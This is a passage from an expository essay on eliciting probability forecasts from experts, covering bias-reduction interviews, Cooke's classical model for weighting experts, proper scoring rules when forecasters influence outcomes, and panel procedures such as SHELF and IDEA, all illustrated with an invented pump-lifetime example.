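The interviewer also tests the curve with new bets. If the median is right, the engineer should be equally happy to bet on either side of 1,000 hours. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reports that most experts strongly prefer one side of such a bet, and that it is then easy to persuade them to move the median. Finally, the interviewer asks whether the engineer would use the curve for real bets.

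The engineer is now 80% sure that the pump will last between 800 and 1,200 hours, and gives it a 10% chance of reaching the target. I made up this example so that the engineer's final estimates match what the evidence supports. With a real system, nobody knows the right answer, and an interviewer who expects experts to be overconfident and optimistic could push an expert too far in the other direction.

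### When the expert cannot be trusted

Sometimes the expert has too much to gain, as in Staël von Holstein and Matheson's example of the person who expects to lead a new weapon programme and win a promotion. The interviewer can point out that leading a programme with large overruns may not help anyone's career. If that fails, the interviewer can change the questions so that the expert can't tell which answers would help the programme. For the pump, the interviewer might ask how quickly a seal wears at different temperatures and calculate the lifetime afterwards. If neither works, the last resort is to disqualify the expert.

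It is hard to know when to disqualify an expert, because a biased answer doesn't show whether its cause is motivational or cognitive. An interviewer could therefore disqualify an engineer who is sincerely optimistic and may be the only person who understands the design. It would be less wasteful to keep the engineer's test results and list of possible failures, and ask someone else for the probabilities.

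### Six steps for handling bias

Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw propose a more general programme, which also appears in Meyer and Booker's *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1990), a handbook written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has six steps:

1. Anticipate which biases the planned session is likely to produce.
2. Redesign the session to make them less likely.
3. Tell the experts about these biases and familiarise them with the procedure.
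4. Watch for signs of bias during the session.
5. Adjust the session at once if signs appear.
6. Check the answers for bias afterwards.

The SRI interview includes most of this, and interviewers can reorder or skip its questions, but it is designed for one expert at a time. The six steps can be applied to any kind of session, including a group meeting or a postal survey. They also start earlier, so someone planning the pump interview could predict that the target would be a problem and remove it from the briefing papers. The SRI interviewer instead tries to correct for a target that the engineer already has in mind. In the last step, an analyst who compares several engineers' answers may notice that they cluster at 1,200 hours.

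The programme depends on someone recognising the signs of bias. Meyer and Booker call countering bias "more art than science". Their handbook has sections on the signs of wishful thinking, anchoring and three other biases. It defines "impression management" and "underestimation of uncertainty", the two closest to expert bias, but has no section on spotting either. This may be because a single narrow range looks much the same whether the expert is overconfident or well informed.

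Meyer and Booker also warn that interviewers and analysts can introduce bias themselves. The risk is greater when an interviewer adjusts the session in response to the answers. If the interviewer asks for more reasons only when a forecast seems too optimistic, even an unbiased engineer's forecast will end up lower.

### Which techniques have passed a test?

Staël von Holstein and Matheson base their method mainly on experience. They report that experts who work without an interviewer often give poor distributions, and that a computer version of the interview almost always produces ranges that are too narrow. Their observations deserve some weight because they had seen many interviews, but they don't report a trial in which similar experts forecast the same quantities with and without the full interview. Existing trials test single techniques.

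One such technique is to fix the values and ask for probabilities, as with the wheel. The interviewer asks, "What is the chance that the pump fails within 900 hours?" instead of "What lifetime has a 25% chance of being too long?" Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two studies, by Seaver and colleagues and by Abbas and colleagues, in which fixed values produced less overconfidence.

An experiment by O'Hagan suggests why it may be hard to start from a probability. He asked people on his courses to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport, a trip that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure they wouldn't exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" they wouldn't exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people asked for a 95% limit just think of a value that seems safe.

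Asking about fixed values can also bias the answers. In another of O'Hagan's experiments, about 180 people estimated the chance that more than 2 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and the chance that more than 8 million were. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average for both. An interviewer who begins by asking about the pump's chance of reaching 1,200 hours may therefore raise all the later answers.

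People also tend to spread their probability too evenly over the ranges they are offered. O'Hagan asked a class how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. People who saw "less than 60" as a single category gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw it split in two gave the parts 10.4% in total. This sample was also small, but if the effect is real, fixed values may reduce overconfidence partly by flattening everyone's distributions, including those of people whose ranges were already wide enough. The effect may also help explain why the weather forecasters who assigned probabilities to fixed ranges did worse than those who chose their own limits.

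An interviewer can also let experts choose their own level of confidence. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked for realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, then asked how sure the expert was that the interval contained the truth. An analyst can convert the answers to a standard confidence level. If an engineer gives 900 to 1,100 hours with a best guess of 1,000 and is 60% sure, stretching the limits in proportion gives an 80% interval of about 867 to 1,133 hours.

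They tested this in three studies with 79 specialists, who made predictions about infectious diseases or marine animals. The converted 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. The surprise rate was therefore 32%, compared with the usual 50% that Kahneman and Tversky reported and the ideal of 20%. In the two studies that compared the four steps with a standard three-question format, the four steps did better by about 0.6 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

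The evidence on imagining bad outcomes is mixed. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work by Chapman and Johnson, who reduced anchoring by asking people for reasons that conflicted with the anchor. But in Newby-Clark and colleagues' study, pessimistic accounts had no effect, and people found them implausible. The SRI interviewer asks people to explain a failure as if it had already happened, which may make the failure more believable. I still expect that asking the engineer why 1,200 hours might be wrong would help more than asking for a pessimistic account.

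Warnings alone seem to do little. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that Baruch Fischhoff's tools for reducing overconfidence had limited success. Practice with feedback works better. It reduced overconfidence in Alpert and Raiffa's students but did not eliminate it.

### Has anyone tested a cure for management bias?

None of these trials measured whether an interview removes management bias. Most dealt with ranges that were too narrow. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) more recently tested ways to reduce this problem, which they call "overprecision". A technique that widens a range could still leave it centred on the target.

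Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all motivational biases hard to correct and call for much more research on them. They found only anecdotal evidence that people shade estimates in favour of a preferred option in risk and decision analysis. Their suggested remedies, such as incentives and using several experts with different opinions, are therefore best treated as sensible advice.

In the software experiments, which are the closest tests, professionals moved their estimates towards a customer's number even after the experimenter told them to ignore it, so an instruction isn't enough. The experiments don't show whether an hour of discussing rewards, earlier projects and possible failures would do better, and the professionals hadn't promised to meet the number.

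A proper trial would need four groups of engineers, all with the same evidence about a pump. Two groups would see a target of 1,200 hours and two would not. In each pair, one group would answer a direct question and the other would go through the full interview. The average estimates might look like this:

| | Direct question | Full interview |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 1,000 hours | 960 hours |
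| Target of 1,200 hours | 1,100 hours | 1,000 hours |

In these invented results, the target raises the engineers' estimates by 100 hours when they answer directly and by 40 hours when they go through the interview, so the interview removes 60% of the target's effect. A researcher who tested only engineers with a target would see the interview lower their estimates from 1,100 to 1,000 hours, the same estimate that engineers without a target give when asked directly, and might conclude that the interview had removed the bias completely. But 40 hours of that drop come from the interview making all the engineers more pessimistic, including those without a target.

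## Can scoring and selecting experts remove the biases?

Scoring can limit the effect of expert bias, because experts who give ranges that are too narrow do badly on questions with known answers and then have little influence on the result. It is less likely to detect management bias, since people seldom have a target to defend when they answer those questions. Keeping people who have a target to defend off the panel is a more direct remedy, but they often know things that nobody else does.

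### How Cooke's classical model works

The best-known scoring method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s. The analyst leaves each expert's forecast unchanged and takes a weighted average of their distributions, with weights that depend on how well each expert answered a set of calibration questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used the method, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes.

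For every quantity, each expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point. (The 5% point is the value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.) These values mark off four ranges, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst works out the share *s* of the true values that fell in each range, and then the mismatch between the two:

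$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

With *N* questions, the calibration score is

$$P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right),$$

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large through bad luck.

Suppose an engineer answers ten questions, and the four ranges contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true values. The mismatch is 0.311, so 2*NI* is 6.22 and the score is about 0.10. If the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, then 2*NI* is 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005. Doubling the number of surprises from four to eight cuts the score by a factor of about 20,000.

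| Below the 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above the 95% point | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because half a true value would have to fall in each tail. The maximum is 0.83, as Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

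Calibration alone would reward experts for being vague, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. For each question, the analyst sets a common range that runs from a little below the lowest value anyone gave to a little above the highest. If *r* is the share of this common range that lies in each of the expert's four ranges, the information score is

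$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

averaged over the questions. Suppose the common range for the pump's lifetime is 500 to 1,500 hours. The engineer who honestly reports the evidence has a 5% point of 743 hours and a 95% point of 1,257, which gives an information score of 0.35. The overconfident engineer's points are 936 and 1,064 hours, and the score is 1.54.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score. If the honest engineer is just as honest on ten calibration questions, and the overconfident engineer just as overconfident, their counts might be 1, 4, 4, 1 and 3, 2, 2, 3 respectively. The honest engineer then gets about 99% of the weight, although the overconfident engineer's distributions are over four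 times as informative.

That is the right result whether the narrow ranges come from a reputation or from something else. It also happens often. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05, and Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found a similar share in later studies. A single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review.

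With only ten questions, however, the score can miss moderate overconfidence. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 saw four true values fall outside their 90% intervals. A well-calibrated expert would see four or more do so only about 1.3% of the time. The expert still gets an acceptable score of 0.10, because the score tests all four counts at once.

The calibration score can also penalise accuracy. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who give identical answers, except that four of one expert's medians are exactly right. A true value that equals the median counts as falling below it, so this expert's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions and advise against reading much into differences between reasonably high scores.

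### Does weighting beat a simple average?

The alternative to weighting experts by performance is to weight them equally, which needs no calibration questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights had the better combined score (calibration times information) in all but one study, but this was an easy test because the weights had been set using the same questions.

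A harder test used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, and the test averaged the results from all of them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

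Performance weights did better than equal weights overall because they gave narrower distributions without losing much calibration. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfect forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights are useful to a buyer who needs a precise forecast, but someone worried only about overconfidence could do about as well with equal weights.

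Averaging helps because overconfident experts often disagree. Suppose one engineer's 90% interval for the pump is 700 to 800 hours and another's is 1,200 to 1,300. The average of their distributions covers both ranges, so it is much wider than either. The analyst has to average the probabilities, though, because averaging the ends of the intervals would give 950 to 1,050 hours, a narrow range that both engineers think very unlikely to contain the truth. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends a common and rather severe mistake.

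Averaging forecasts does not protect against a shared target. If every engineer centres their forecast on 1,200 hours, the average will also be centred on 1,200 hours, however the analyst weights the forecasts.

The statistical tests have met several objections. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the weights perform on questions that weren't used to set them. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue in the comment. Clemen removed one question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

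Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head likewise leaves only 32% for heads, so the test makes a sensible method look bad whichever toss is removed. This is a good reason to remove several questions at once.

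The result depends, however, on how many questions are removed. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with only 20% of the questions, performance weights won in 19 of the 33 studies, which is hardly better than chance. They prefer to use 80% because weights based on a few questions are unstable. That seems reasonable, but the result is less decisive than the figure of 26 suggests. The evidence doesn't come only from Cooke, which helps. Eggstaff and colleagues, who wrote the original version of the computer code, found that performance weights won in 45 of 62 studies.

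Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to be honest about every quantity. Cooke's proof that they reward honesty applies to an expert's average performance over many questions. With only ten questions, an expert who expects too few true values to fall outside their ranges could give a deliberately absurd range for one question to raise the number.

### Would the scores reveal management bias?

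All these tests used calibration questions because, as Colson and Cooke note, the quantities people want to forecast can rarely be observed in time. The tests still suggest that some people are consistently better calibrated than others. When Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers between the members of each panel, the differences between experts became much smaller than in the real panels. An overconfident expert is therefore likely to be overconfident again, at least on similar questions.

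Management bias may not show up in the answers to calibration questions, because it depends on having a target. Suppose the questions are about pumps made by other companies. The project manager answers them well, with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, while an outside engineer has counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2. If their distributions are equally informative, the manager gets 89% of the weight. When they forecast the new pump, the manager centres the forecast on the target of 1,200 hours and so gives the pump a 50% chance of lasting that long. The outside engineer gives it 10%, which is what the evidence supports. The weighted forecast is 46%, which is worse than the 30% that a simple average would have given.

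The problem is the choice of questions, since the formula does penalise a forecast centred in the wrong place. Suppose the manager had instead forecast ten of the company's own pumps, each with a target as ambitious as the new pump's, and had centred every range on the target. The counts would be about 4, 5, 1 and 0, giving a calibration score of 0.002.

Questions like this are hard to find. If they are about earlier pumps, the manager may remember how those turned out, and has no reason to defend a target for a finished project. Better questions would be about the present project and have answers that arrive soon, such as the result of next month's seal test or the delivery date of the first casing. Hanea and Nane also consider predictions from the same field the most desirable kind of calibration question, although they say analysts usually have to use a less desirable kind.

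A Dutch property study came close to checking forecasts about the experts' own business. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at an investment firm forecast 16 office rent indices for Dutch cities, which served as calibration questions, and the rents of 15 properties that the firm managed. Cooke and Goossens report that the portfolio managers had better calibration scores than the risk analysts, and that one manager received all the weight. A year later, the firm could also check the forecasts of its own rents. On all 31 quantities, a performance-weighted combination scored 0.82 and a simple average scored 0.005.

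This is mildly reassuring about people who forecast their own business. But the evidence comes from only one firm, the later results also helped set the final weights, and the managers may not have had rent targets. Excluding the managers for having a stake would have left the panel with its two worst-calibrated members.

### When forecasters control the outcome

Asking the manager to forecast next month's test creates a new problem, because the manager can influence the result. Methods for rewarding accurate forecasts usually assume that forecasters cannot affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

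Take a quadratic penalty, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance of success is *p* and the manager states *f*, the average penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating the chance. It is zero when the manager is honest, which is why statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty from uncertainty, which even an honest manager incurs. It is highest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when success or failure is certain.

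A manager who controls the outcome can therefore reduce the penalty by making the result more predictable. Suppose the pump has a 60% chance of passing the test, so an honest forecast receives an average penalty of 0.24. Careful work might raise the chance to 90% and lower the average penalty to 0.09. But the manager could also neglect the pump until its chance of passing fell to 5%, which would lower the average penalty to about 0.05 with much less effort. A manager who improves a pump's chance of passing from 10% to 50% even raises the average penalty, from 0.09 to 0.25.

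Few managers would sabotage their own pump to look like good forecasters, because they usually gain much more from success. The danger can also be removed by design: pay a bonus *B* for success and multiply the quadratic penalty by *k*. An honest manager then expects

$$Bp - k\,p(1-p),$$

which always rises with *p* as long as *B* is at least *k*. The bonus for success therefore has to be at least as large as the worst possible penalty for a bad forecast. This removes the reason for sabotage, but it leaves the manager hoping for success, and in Mayraz's experiment people's hopes biased their forecasts even when accuracy paid well.

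A forecast can also change the outcome because other people act on it. In the earlier funding example, a system has a 70% chance of meeting its target if a sponsor pays for a redesign and a 20% chance otherwise. Suppose the sponsor will pay only if the engineer forecasts at least 50%. Forecasts of 70% and 20% would then both be accurate, because only the first secures the funding. The average quadratic penalty is 0.21 for the first and 0.16 for the second. An engineer who cares only about minimizing this penalty will forecast 20%, and the system will not get its redesign.

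Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a review board orders extra tests only if the forecast is below 50%, and the system's chance of success is 80% with the tests and 30% without. A forecast below 50% then raises the chance to 80%, while a forecast of 50% or more leaves it at 30%.

Researchers have found only partial solutions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, looked for rules that get experts to make forecasts they will still believe after announcing them. For yes-or-no questions, rules can bring experts as close to such forecasts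 as desired, provided that the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers, such as which month a system will be ready.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts. The engineer would say "70% with the redesign and 20% without", and neither number depends on what the sponsor does after hearing it. The SRI interviewers handled decisions the same way. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still fail, because only one of the two numbers can be scored. An engineer who wanted the lower penalty could say "30% with the redesign and 20% without". The sponsor would refuse the money, and nobody would find out that the 30% was false. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker and add a suitably scaled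 scoring rule, much like the manager's bonus and penalty.

### Witnesses and advocates

It may be simpler to have someone else make the forecast. In NUREG-1150, a large US study of severe accident risk at nuclear reactors, an employee of a pump manufacturer knew things that the expert panel did not about how a pump would perform under severe stress. Putting the employee on the panel could have looked like a conflict of interest, so the employee testified as a witness instead, and the panel decided how much weight to give the testimony. Winkler and colleagues present this as a way to keep relevant information without letting a biased person give the probabilities.

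The arrangement addresses management bias, since panellists have no target of their own to meet. But a witness who says "we expect 1,200 hours" could still anchor the panel, as customers' numbers did in the software experiments. Having the witness describe test results and known faults, but leave out the target and any personal forecast, would reduce this risk.

Selecting experts does less to reduce expert bias and could even make it worse. Winkler and colleagues list selection criteria that include awards, positions held, reputation among scientists and having no stake in the findings. A panel chosen this way consists of widely recognised authorities. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) recommends recruiting a varied group instead, because such credentials are a poor guide to performance.

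The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) turned the idea of separate roles into a general procedure in its 1997 guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee distinguished between proponents, who argue for a particular theory or model, and evaluators, who listen to all the proponents and give probabilities that reflect the range of views informed specialists could defend. In the pump example, the project's chief engineer could, as a proponent, argue as hard as they liked that the design will last 1,200 hours, because everyone would know this was advocacy.

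Evaluators might also feel less pressure to sound certain, because a wide range from an evaluator reflects disagreement among specialists rather than the evaluator's own ignorance. That should reduce expert bias, but the same person may be a proponent at one meeting and an evaluator at another, and it is probably hard to drop a view one has just defended.

Weighting experts to represent a whole field can preserve the field's management bias. Cooke and Goossens quote a passage from the SSHAC guidance in which an analyst might give an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, to represent the wider community. If most pump engineers have got used to repeating contract targets, the outlier may be the only one making a forecast, and the analyst would give that forecast almost no weight.

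### Private estimates and group discussion

Two other procedures, IDEA and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), keep the experts in one role but control when they hear from each other. In both, as Hanea and colleagues describe, the experts privately write down their estimates and reasons, then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator's help. In IDEA, each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates with equal or performance-based weights. In SHELF, the group tries to agree on a single distribution. O'Hagan, one of SHELF's developers, suggests that the experts ask what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion.

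The private first round should help people who have a realistic forecast but are afraid to give it. A junior engineer can write "1,000 hours" before the chief engineer has said "1,200". IDEA also keeps the final answers private, whereas a SHELF group has to agree in front of the chief engineer. But taking the view of SHELF's impartial observer, who has no contract to fulfil, may make it easier for a manager to set the target aside.

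Discussion could reduce expert bias by showing people evidence they had overlooked. For example, an engineer who has allowed only for worn bearings may widen an estimated range after a colleague mentions gritty water. Hanea and colleagues report that people in IDEA groups tend to stay close to their first estimates unless they hear a good reason to change them, and that discussion usually improves the group's judgement. For SHELF, they cite one study with three experts, in which the group's distribution was better than any expert's initial one.

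Neither IDEA nor SHELF helps much if all the experts work for the company and know the target. Their private estimates will start near 1,200 hours, and the discussion may convince them that they were right. Including people from outside the company matters more here than which procedure is used. There is little evidence to guide that choice because, according to Hanea and colleagues, nobody has compared the classical model, IDEA and SHELF in a large enough experiment.

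### What a panel loses without insiders

Witnesses can answer only the questions the panel thinks to ask. An engineer on the pump project may know that the team stopped one test early, or that the seal supplier is about to lose its best technician. Panellists who have never worked on the project might not ask about either, and a witness who wants the project to succeed has no reason to bring them up. Insiders also have impressions they can't easily put into words, such as a feeling that the latest prototype sounds wrong.

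Whether to exclude an insider's forecast depends on how the bias compares with the extra knowledge. Suppose an insider's estimates of pump lifetimes are too high by *b* hours on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 120 hours. An outsider's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 200 hours. The insider's mean squared error is *b*² + 120² and the outsider's is 200², so the insider does better as long as

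$$b < \sqrt{200^2 - 120^2} = 160 \text{ hours}.$$

An insider who moved halfway from 1,000 hours to the target of 1,200 would give an estimate 100 hours too high, but still more accurate than the outsider's. An insider who gave the target itself would be 200 hours too high, and that estimate would be less accurate than the outsider's. A panel that learned most of what the insider knew would do better than either.

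In practice nobody knows *b*, but a company that builds many pumps could find out. The analyst could use the insider as a witness and privately record the insider's forecast after the panel has finished. This would add only a few minutes to the work, whereas a full study with the classical model usually takes one to three person-months, according to Cooke and Goossens. Once enough pumps had worn out, the company could see whether the panel had been more accurate than the excluded insiders.
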